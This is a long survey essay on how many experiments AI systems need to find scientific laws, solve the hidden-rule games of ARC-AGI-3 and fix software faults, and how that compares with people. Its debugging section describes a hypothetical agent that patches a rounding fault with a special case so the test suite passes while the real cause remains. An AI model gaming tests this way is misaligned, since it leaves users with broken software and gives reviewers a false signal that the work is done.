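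Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses. A $10 test can check any one of them, and a $15 test can split the set in half. Checking them one at a time costs $43.75 on average, and halving the set three times costs $45. The cheapest plan is to halve it once and then check the remaining four one at a time, which costs $37.50 on average. A program that always bought the cheapest test would miss this plan.

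Considering every possible sequence of experiments takes too long when there are many of them. The robot therefore estimated the total price by adding the price of the next experiment to the average price of the others multiplied by the number still to come. It estimated that number from the entropy of the remaining hypotheses, which is another form of the information floor.

King's team tested the method on genes whose functions were already known. It reached the answer at a lower cost than choosing experiments at random or always choosing the cheapest one. But graduate student volunteers in computer science and biology did about as well as the robot in both cost and number of trials, so its acceleration factor against them was close to 1.

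The team completed Adam, the robot that SforSingularity later used as an example, at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 yeast enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days, but this figure measures throughput rather than how many experiments it needed to make a discovery.

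One of Adam's conclusions, that a certain gene codes for the enzyme glutaminase, appears to have been wrong. Adam reached it after experiments with 11 nutrients and related substances. The gene helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam's model of yeast didn't include that kind of regulation, so Adam could not choose an experiment to test this explanation.

Later work has extended this approach to models of an organism's entire metabolism. In the simulations of *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, experiments chosen to distinguish between hypotheses cost a tenth as much as experiments chosen at random. The program had to restore gene functions that the researchers had removed from the model, so it could always express the correct hypothesis.

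### LLM-AutoSciLab

Adam could consider only the kinds of hypothesis that its designers had provided for. A language model can propose hypotheses in almost any field, and Kabra and colleagues used one in this way in LLM-AutoSciLab, which they released in May 2026. The system repeats these steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the results so far and proposes possible laws in batches of five. The program discards unusable ones and groups the rest by mathematical form. It stops when another batch barely changes the mix of forms, or after 20 proposals.
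2. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, reads a summary of these proposals. It names a favourite, some alternatives and the ranges of conditions in which an experiment might separate them.
3. An ordinary algorithm samples conditions within those ranges and picks a few where the predictions disagree most.
4. A simulator returns the results. From time to time the program refits the laws to all the data and also runs PySR, software that searches for equations.
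5. The program refits the leading law to random resamples of the data. If the resulting predictions are stable enough, it stops trying to separate laws and chooses experiments that reduce the remaining uncertainty within the favoured one.

When the budget runs out, GPT-4o-mini chooses a final answer from the best candidates.

Kabra and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated problems. NewtonBench, which other researchers created, covers 12 areas of physics with altered laws, so recalling textbook physics is not enough. They built the other two sets themselves and call them ActiveSciBench. One contains 57 enzyme reactions with seven adjustable conditions, some of which have no effect. The other contains 45 gene networks, and the system has to find every link between genes and determine whether each link activates or represses. Each query to the simulator counts as one experiment.

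| Problems | Queries allowed | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best competing method | Language model without the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | 20 | 67.6% | 24.5% | at most 7.4% |
| Enzyme reactions | 60 | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Gene networks | 20 | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

These are the shares of problems for which each method found the correct form of the law or the exact network. Predicting the numbers well was easier. On NewtonBench, Bayesian optimisation followed by PySR predicted the numbers very accurately for 68.5 per cent of the problems, but found the correct law for only 24.5 per cent.

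The best competitor on the enzyme reactions also chose experiments on which candidate laws disagreed, but its candidates came from a fixed list written by people. On the easy problems, which use standard textbook laws, it found the correct law 78 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for LLM-AutoSciLab. On the hard ones it found no correct laws, while LLM-AutoSciLab found 43 per cent. On these problems, the language model's main contribution was therefore to propose laws missing from the list.

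Kabra and colleagues say that the strongest competing methods needed two to five times as many queries to match their system. The detailed figures vary more. On NewtonBench, according to an appendix, the competing methods needed 2.2 to 2.9 times as many. On the gene networks, most methods that chose their own experiments needed at least 3.9 times as many, but GIES, an older program that analyses a fixed set of experiments, needed only 1.3 times as many (26 queries instead of 20). Elsewhere, they say that the second-best method on both sets of problems still hadn't matched their system after five times as many queries, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix.

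The system also had help that a real scientist would lack. Its memory could include a candidate law's error measured against the true law. If a law from the middle of a run scored clearly better against the true law, the system kept it as the final answer. This may have raised the system's accuracy and made the reduction in experiments look larger. The main tests also had no measurement error. When Kabra and colleagues added a moderate amount, the system exactly recovered a much smaller share of the gene networks.

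All the competing methods were automated, so the factor of two to five does not show how many queries a chemist or biologist would have needed.

### The Model Discovery Agent

In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, August 2026), the language model has a narrower role and only proposes laws. Statistical software fits each law to the data and estimates its probability, with a penalty for every adjustable constant. To choose an experiment, the program measures how much the laws disagree, giving more weight to the probable ones, which approximates expected information gain. If even the best law fits badly, the program prompts the language model for more laws.

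Murphy tested the agent on the same 57 enzyme reactions, giving it three measurements to start with and letting it choose 22 more, and then measured its error in predicting new experiments. The agent's error fell faster than that of LLM-AutoSciLab, although both used the same language model, GPT-5.6-Luna. In one example with 15 measurements, the agent's error was 0.033, against 0.750 for LLM-AutoSciLab. LLM-AutoSciLab did better in another example, a reaction with an unusual law, where its error was 0.018, against 0.115 for the agent.

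The two systems did not start with the same knowledge. Murphy's agent began with the nine standard enzyme laws that form the core of the benchmark, so part of its advantage may come from that list. The comparison also covers only 115 of 171 attempted runs, because Murphy left out the runs where LLM-AutoSciLab could not be scored at every budget.

The agent also did well on problems with hidden processes. In one set, it had to predict the blood sugar of 30 simulated diabetes patients. After two initial experiments, it chose four more from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. In another, it studied simulated nerve cells by choosing eight patterns of electric current from a list of 90.

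Murphy also tested a newer language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, without this machinery. In one version, the model chose most of the experiments itself and then predicted new results directly from the data. In another, it made its predictions from the experiments that the agent had chosen. Both versions did worse than the full system on all three sets of problems. Since the model did worse even with the agent's well-chosen data, much of the agent's advantage must come from fitting explicit equations. Murphy did not test people either.

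### Planning a whole study

Besides choosing the next measurement, a researcher has to decide which experiments a study needs as a whole. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on this task using 300 published machine learning papers. They gave the models each paper's task, related work and method, and asked them to plan the experiments. GPT-5.2 then scored each plan out of 30 by comparing it with the published one.

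The average mark was 14.81, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 18.62. The models were better at deciding what kinds of experiment to run than at choosing suitable datasets, competing methods and measures of success. Web search made no significant difference for five of the seven models, and GPT-5.2 did worse with it. A procedure that split the planning into stages and gave the models specialised tools raised the average mark by about 2.8 points.

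These marks measure how complete and suitable a plan is compared with what the human authors did. A plan that reached the same conclusion with fewer experiments could lose marks for the ones it left out, so the test can't show whether language models need fewer experiments than people. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### The case for choosing at random

All the methods above use current beliefs to choose the next experiment. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman argue in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* that this can make research worse. They released the study as a preprint, and the journal *Collective Intelligence* published a version in February 2026.

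They simulated groups of scientists studying an artificial world. Each observation consisted of several measurements, and the observations formed clusters. A scientist set the value of one measurement and observed the others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to compress the observations and reconstruct them. The scientists shared data or theories.

Dubova and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next observation. Some scientists looked near earlier observations that their theory explained well, and others looked near those it explained badly. A third group looked where their theory disagreed with a colleague's, a fourth tried to make observations as different as possible from their earlier ones, and a fifth chose at random.

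Across about 9,000 simulations, the scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with the most accurate theories of the whole world. Those who looked for confirmation did worst, and those who looked for disagreement also did significantly worse than the random group. Yet both of these groups appeared to be succeeding, because they had gathered a narrow set of observations that was easy to explain. Their theories fitted their own data better than the random group's theories fitted its data. The random group still did better when the scientists could make only a few observations or started with good theories.

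*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which charts people read most accurately. The researcher could choose the types of chart, the task and the data at random instead of following a hunch, but somebody would still have to decide which charts and tasks to select from.

Some readers of the preprint objected that random choice works only when there are few possibilities to search. In the chemist's example, one measurement at any concentration above 5 is enough to decide between the two laws. If the concentration can be anything from 0 to 20, a random choice has a 75 per cent chance of landing there, and clever selection can hardly improve on that. But if an experiment has seven adjustable conditions, as in the enzyme problems, and is informative only when each is within a particular tenth of its range, a random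 choice would succeed on average once in ten million attempts. Dubova and colleagues found that the random group still did best when they varied the number of measurements and clusters, but their worlds were much simpler than most scientific problems.

Their disagreement method also differs from the one in LLM-AutoSciLab. It finds an *earlier* observation on which two theories disagree and makes a new observation close to it. If the chemist had measured only up to a concentration of 2, this method would usually suggest another measurement near 2. LLM-AutoSciLab compares predictions for conditions that nobody has tested, so it could suggest 20 next. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against LLM-AutoSciLab's way of choosing experiments.

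The results of Kabra and colleagues nevertheless support part of the warning. On NewtonBench, the program that chose experiments to distinguish between laws on a fixed list found the correct law for 11 per cent of the problems. PySR, given measurements chosen without regard to any hypothesis, succeeded on 24 per cent. On the enzyme reactions, where the list contained many of the right ingredients, the fixed-list program succeeded on 32 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for PySR. If every law on a list is wrong, the experiment that best separates them may reveal little about the right one.

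In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. She warns of a cycle in which researchers grow more confident because how they choose experiments keeps them from seeing results that would prove them wrong.

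## Learning hidden rules: AI agents and people compared by number of moves

Only one of the studies of experiment selection above, on the 2004 yeast robot, had people do the same task. Games with hidden rules make it much easier to compare people with AI agents, because each move is an experiment on an unknown system, both can start from the same position, and software records every move.

The largest comparison of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, an American organisation that tests AI on puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine the rules that earlier levels introduced. Nothing changes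 between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to keep prior knowledge out of the games. They avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and resemblances to existing video games. Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. To make sure that players could not win by luck, the designers also had software press keys at random for up to a million steps, and they allowed only the easy opening levels to be beatable this way.

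### The scoring formula

ARC Prize scores each level by relative human action efficiency:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of moves the AI took to complete the level, and h is the number a typical first-time human player took. The ratio h ÷ a is the acceleration factor with a person as the baseline. Squaring it increases the penalty for wasted moves. Only moves that affect the game count, so an agent can reason or run its own code for any length of time between moves.

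Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 moves:

| AI's moves | Acceleration factor | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 115% |
| 19 | 1.05 | 111% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves, which here would be 100. The technical report's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115 per cent as the maximum score for a level, but the formula printed in the report applies that limit before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent.

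The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7 per cent, however well it plays them. The total is the average over all the games and can't exceed 100 per cent, which is roughly the human level. An agent that needs a tenth as many moves as a person therefore gets the same total as one that needs slightly fewer.

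The number of moves is also hard to work out from a total score. An agent could score 50 per cent by completing every level with 41 per cent more moves than the baseline, or by matching people on half the games and scoring zero on the rest. In a game with five levels, an agent that earns 115 per cent on each of the first four can get a perfect 100 per cent overall even if it takes about 20 per cent more moves than the baseline on the last.

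### The human players

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation obtained its human baselines. The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. Each person received about $130, plus $5 for every game completed, and had one attempt at each game. The players got the same short instructions as the AI models, and most games had about ten players each.

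ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. But in the records that the foundation published for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All the players of one game completed it, while 12 of the 14 players of another failed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

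The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so on late levels it leaves out everyone who had already got stuck. A critic on an internet forum, momom2, objected that this method guarantees humans a high score and that the cap on scores prevents anyone from measuring better-than-human play. The first objection matters less when an AI beats the baseline, because the typical person did worse than the baseline. The second is correct, so the interesting evidence is in the move counts rather than the scores.

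The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026 after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could add many moves. At the same time, it raised the limit for each level from 100 to 115 per cent. Scores rose by about half a percentage point, a meaningful increase for the models of the time.

People also had little reason to limit their moves. They earned money for completing games, and because sessions had a fixed length, they could earn more by guessing quickly than by stopping to think. The AI models didn't know how they would be scored either, but they reason before each move by default. If each move had reduced their earnings, people might well have used fewer.

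### Results from March to December 2026

ARC Prize runs its official tests of commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish. Another 55 are reserved for its competition, and the remaining 25 are public. These are the main official results:

| Result reported in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
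| August | Claude Opus 5 | standard | about 30% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | provider adapter | 100% |

The March figure is based on the revised scoring rule. At the launch, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, at 0.37 per cent.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features of the developer's own service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, the adapter condenses it instead of cutting off the beginning.

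OpenAI had shown in July how much these features mattered. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff watched GPT-5.6 Sol play badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. The higher score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

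Outside developers soon scored much higher on the public games by building more elaborate harnesses. The developers of one harness, Schema, reported 99 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement quoted by the commenter westurner. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in a harness called AVO, which completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves.

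The newest results come from the foundation's announcement of 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter. The research company Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so strong play no longer depends on access to a commercial model.

### Half as many moves as the median player

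The best evidence on move counts concerns GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that the model used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, the model ran with the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level. With that reduction, it would take about 19 moves on a level where the median player took 40.

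The acceleration factor is therefore about 2. This is approximate because the average of the percentages saved on levels of different lengths may not equal the percentage saved over all the moves together. The same run scored 98.6 per cent, so the capped score reflects little of the advantage.

Astra needed clearly fewer experiments than people did on games that neither side was supposed to have seen. But the people were ordinary members of the public, and the comparison is with the median among those who finished the level. The published figures don't show how Astra would compare with the quickest player on each level, or with a scientist told to use as few moves as possible.

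The AI agents and the people may also have differed in how much practice they had. By September the public games had been online for months, and developers could have trained models on them or on imitations. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, given a grid containing only numbers, referred to the colours that those puzzles assign to each number, although nobody had told it about them. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to limit the advantage from such training. Many of the people had presumably had practice too, from years of playing video games.

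The games are also unusually easy to investigate. Buntz notes that ARC Prize itself cautions that they are bounded and deterministic. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, so one trial can establish what a chemist with a noisy instrument would need several trials to establish. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. We can't assume that a factor of 2 in these games would also hold in a laboratory.

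### Writing the rules as a program

Schema saves moves by turning what the agent has learned into a working copy of the game. The method has four steps:

1. The agent makes some moves in the real game and keeps a record of what happened after each one.
2. A language model writes a program that takes a position and a move and predicts the next position.
3. The harness runs the program on every recorded move. If any prediction is wrong, the model revises the program and tests it again.
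4. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent searches inside it for a sequence of moves that wins, then plays that sequence in the real game. If the game does something unexpected, the agent adds the surprise to the record and returns to the third step.

The agent tests the program against past observations, so testing uses no moves. A person playing from memory may forget that a theory conflicts with something that happened thirty moves ago, but the agent's test would reveal the conflict because the program has to reproduce the entire record.

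When a prediction is wrong, the model can add an exception to its program or look for a rule that explains the failure. Suppose a door usually stays shut but opened on moves 12 and 20. The model could add a special rule for those two moves, and the program would fit the record again. Or it could suppose that the game keeps a hidden count, perhaps of how many times the player has touched a certain tile, and that the door opens when the count reaches three. Both programs fit the past moves, but only the second could predict when the door will open on the next level. Schema's developers compare this to the choice physicists faced when experiments failed to detect the medium in which light was supposed to travel. Hendrik Lorentz kept the medium and adjusted the laws, while Einstein dropped it and changed the description of space and time.

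Several programs may fit the record equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that a program is right. The agent can then look for a move for which they predict different results, as LLM-AutoSciLab does with candidate laws.

The largest saving comes from planning. If a level has four direction keys and only one sequence of eight moves wins, there are 4^8, or 65,536, possible sequences. Playing them all in the real game would take more than half a million moves. A program that simulates the game correctly at 1,000 steps per second could try them all in about nine minutes. The agent would then make only eight moves in the real game, plus those it had used to learn the rules.

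However, the computation grows quickly with the number of moves. If the winning sequence had sixteen moves, the same search would take about two years. A practical planner has to recognise when different sequences lead to the same position, and explore that position only once. The language model also has to write the program and rewrite it after each surprise, which uses a lot of text. The harness from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses fewer tokens by keeping the game's history in an external file and having the agent look up only the relevant parts. In the research behind this method, it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and a similar harness, WorldModeler, for comparable scores.

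AVO also worked without a program of the rules. Its agent plays the game directly, reading each position as a grid of text. A persistent memory stores what the agent has learned, and a supervisor component steps in when the agent keeps repeating itself. NVIDIA had first used the same agent to speed up software for its chips. On the public games, it took about 12 per cent fewer moves than VISTA, another harness in which Claude Opus 5 plays directly. NVIDIA warns that the two harnesses differ in too many ways to tell which feature reduced the number of moves. In limited trials with different models, GPT-5.6 Sol often reached a given level in less time, but Claude Opus 5 was more sample-efficient, reaching it in fewer moves.

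GPT-6 Astra seems to do part of Schema's work in its own reasoning. ARC Prize's staff saw it express the rules of a game as logical statements and invent a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. The results at different levels of reasoning effort also show that saving moves doesn't always raise the computing bill:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
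| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the highest effort setting cost little more than half as much as the medium setting. Every move requires at least one more call to the model, so an agent that thinks longer but makes fewer moves can cost less. Even so, the cheapest run in the table cost an average of about $315 a game over 55 games, while a human tester's whole session cost about $130.

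### What the harness contributes

The same model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 98.6 per cent with another, at the same reasoning effort and on the same set of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to crediting the model with the higher score. In March, ARC Prize had said its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who had designed software around it.

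Its early tests showed why. Researchers developed harnesses on three public games, and the foundation then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. A harness can contain a strategy that suits certain games, in which case its designers have already done some of the experimenting.

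High scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on them just by replaying recorded human moves. The public games are also easier than the semi-private ones. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public set and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize lists several other public results close to 100 per cent on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, including one that cost only $400, but doesn't check them. Claude Opus 5's jump from about 30 to 100 per cent can't measure what AVO added either, because the two tests differed in the harness, the reasoning setting and the way they were run.

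The provider adapter, by contrast, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses its history. Developers use the same features in ordinary products, and neither is specific to these games. Human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after every move gives the model a disadvantage that they didn't have. The result with the adapter is therefore fairer for comparing how many experiments people and models need.

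It is still a result for one combination of model and harness. No published figure shows that Astra, with the standard harness, uses half as many moves as people, and its score of 62.7 per cent means that it left levels unfinished, wasted moves or both.

### ARIA's invented worlds

An agent can win a game without stating its rules. ARIA's tests of June 2026 are closer to science because its agent, Albert, has to report the laws it finds. The five simulated worlds are loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and the study of cause and effect. Each has about five invented rules and three to six instruments. ARIA keeps the details secret so they don't end up in future models' training data.

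ARIA ran every model three times in each world and counted the rules in its best attempt:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Cause and effect | all but one | all |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Each of the last three worlds had rules that no model found. The newest models did much better than those from six months earlier, and they can evidently discover some laws that contradict what they learned in training.

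The scoring is generous in two ways. It takes the best of three attempts, so a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world on any single run has a 70 per cent chance of solving it at least once. It also does not penalise wrong rules, so a model that reports three true rules and two false ones gets the same mark as one that reports only the three true ones. But a partly correct rule earns no credit. Other language models did the marking, and people checked many of their decisions.

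This first test doesn't measure sample efficiency. ARIA compared the models' scores with their running time, not with the number of experiments.

The alloy task comes closer, because each experiment after the first 15 lowers the final score. The agent mixes 40 base compounds to make a material of the highest possible quality, on a scale up to 100. Even if each compound could only be present or absent, there would be about a trillion mixtures, and the agent can vary every amount continuously. Each experiment returns noisy readings of conductivity, hardness, and resistance to heat and corrosion. ARIA scores the chosen mixture by its true quality, so an agent that relies on one lucky reading loses points.

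ARIA ran each model 50 times in each of several configurations. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. The Gemini models tended to fit statistical models to the data and then run large searches, which often exceeded the time or memory limits. GPT-5.4 usually kept its best mixture so far and tried small variations on it. The difference in experiment counts reflects strategy as much as ability, and it can't be converted into an acceleration factor because the two models reached different levels of quality.

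GPT-5.4's average fell further, to about 22.5 experiments, when it could also keep advice from earlier runs. ARIA blocked it from saving recipes, so it could record only general lessons, such as repeating a promising measurement before trusting it. The 22.5 figure excludes the experiments in earlier runs that produced those lessons.

Extra tools and memory did not reliably improve the final scores. Some agents spent their time debugging programs that were more complicated than the task required. The only outside comparison was an optimisation program that ARIA's staff, who already knew how the problem worked, wrote for this task with the help of a coding tool. No human scientists tried the alloy task or explored the five worlds, so nobody knows how many experiments they would have needed to make an equally good alloy, or whether they would have found the missing rules.

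## Finding and fixing faults in software

Looking for a fault in a program is much like learning a game with hidden rules. The program does something unexpected, and each run is an experiment that shows a little of what happens inside. But the programmer can also read the code, and can find some faults without experiments.

### The debugging cycle

Debugging follows the cycle that Platt described for research, with possible causes as the hypotheses. The programmer finds steps that reproduce the fault on demand, lists the possible causes, and runs tests to distinguish between them. When one cause remains, the programmer changes the code, confirms that the fault is gone, and runs a test suite to check that nothing else has broken. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with a known answer.

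*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) turns this cycle into instructions for an agent. Before changing any code, the agent must trigger the failure with a short script, trace it back to the first line where the program's data go wrong, and state the cause as a claim that a test could refute. The agent also may not ignore an error message, force a wrong output into an acceptable range, or add a special case for the failing example, because any of these could make a failing test pass without fixing the cause.

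### A missing cent

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a faulty shopping program that calculates a total one cent too low. In a simplified version, a lamp that normally costs $20.45 is half price. Half of 20.45 is 10.225, which the shop rounds up, so the test expects $10.23, but the program returns $10.22.

The price list might say $20.44, the discount might be slightly more than half, the program might round halves down, or the computer might store the number inexactly. All four causes could produce $10.22, so running the failing test again can't tell them apart. Here is how two agents might proceed:

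| Run | Agent that edits and reruns | Agent that measures first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduces the fault: $10.22 | Reproduces the fault: $10.22 |
| 2 | Reloads the price list: $10.22 | Prints the price (20.45), the discount (0.5) and the unrounded total (10.2249999999999996) |
| 3 | Rewrites the discount calculation: $10.22 | Switches to exact decimal arithmetic, rounding halves up: $10.23 |
| 4 | Changes the rounding rule so that halves go up: $10.22 | Runs the whole test suite, which passes |
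| 5 | Adds half a cent before rounding: $10.23 | |
| 6 | Runs the whole test suite: an order that should cost $3.33 now costs $3.34 | |
| 7 | Adds the half cent only to half-price orders: the whole suite passes | |

Most programs store fractions in binary, which cannot represent 10.225 exactly, just as decimals cannot represent a third. The stored number is slightly below the halfway point between 10.22 and 10.23, so even a rule that rounds halves up will round it down. The measuring agent's second run ruled out the price and the discount as causes, and showed that a new rounding rule would not be enough to fix the fault.

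The editing agent used seven runs instead of four and still got the wrong answer. Its program now charges $10.23 for a half-price item listed at $20.44, which should cost $10.22. The test suite contains no item that would reveal the error.

Measuring first isn't always the better choice, because the measurement itself costs a run. Suppose there are four possible causes, each edit tests one of them, and the agent's first guess is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the other three causes are equally likely, and the agent needs three edits on average. The expected number of edits is then

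p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Measuring and then making one edit takes two runs, so measuring saves runs on average only if the first guess is less than 50% likely to be right.

### From debug-gym to current models

Microsoft released debug-gym in March 2025 to find out whether language models could use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line and shows the values of its variables. Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 50 steps and 10 edits per fault. They tested three versions of the agent on 300 real faults from open-source Python projects:

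| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The debugger helped the stronger models most. In a separate set of short programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once paused the faulty code, printed several variables and fixed the fault with a single edit. It also handled the missing cent well, using the debugger to check how Python would round 10.225 before changing the rounding.

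Yuan and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of edits. But looking at a variable also tests the program, and the agents with a debugger took more steps in total when they succeeded. The table therefore shows that measurement helped them solve more faults, but not that they needed fewer experiments.

Debuggers also suit agents poorly in some ways. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) points out that debuggers rely on long sequences of tiny commands, such as "run the next line" or "print this variable". It calls for tools that return a summary of the program's state instead.

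Models have improved a great deal since then. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 84.4 per cent. Debug-gym used a different selection of problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, tested whether current models need to run a program at all. They put 610 single-line faults into 144 short Python programs and asked three models to name the faulty line. In case the models remembered the originals from training, the researchers also rewrote the programs, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, without changing what they did. These are the results for the rewritten programs:

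| Model | Located by reading alone | Located with optional tools | Scripts run per fault, when optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 0.2 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 2.2 |

When the first guess is this good, the calculation above shows that it is better to skip the measurement. Luna 6 ran about one script for every five faults and still removed almost half of its errors, while Sol 6.1 ran about one per fault without improving its accuracy. When Daxerer and colleagues told the models to gather evidence before answering, Luna 6 averaged 12.5 debugger actions per fault and used 27 times as much text as it did without tools, but its accuracy rose by only another 0.6 percentage points.

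These were very easy conditions for debugging. The original programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long and came with a precise description of what they should do. The models also knew that each program contained exactly one fault. In a large program, an agent can't read everything, and the description of the fault may be a user's vague complaint.

### Runs, edits and wrong diagnoses

Agents leave a transcript of every step, which lets researchers count their runs and edits on larger programs. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified. When the agents wrote their own test files, they ran them an average of 4.8 times for problems they solved and 6.5 times for problems they didn't. The files contained more statements that print values than statements that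 check them. Claude Opus 4.5's files for solved problems had about 20 print statements and 5 checks per problem, so much of this testing consisted of measuring values.

Much of this testing may also have been unnecessary. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4 per cent of the problems and solved 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved the same number of problems as before. When they asked Kimi not to write tests, it read about half as much text and solved 13 fewer of the 500 problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

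The higher number of runs on unsolved problems could mean that those problems were harder. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) checked this by comparing attempts at the same problem, using 9,374 transcripts from 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 problems. Successful attempts tended to be longer. Agents did better when they read more of the code before editing it and did more checking afterwards. On one problem that needed a one-line fix, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and one using GPT-4 took 36. Claude read the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 syntax errors while editing it, and never ran the project's tests.

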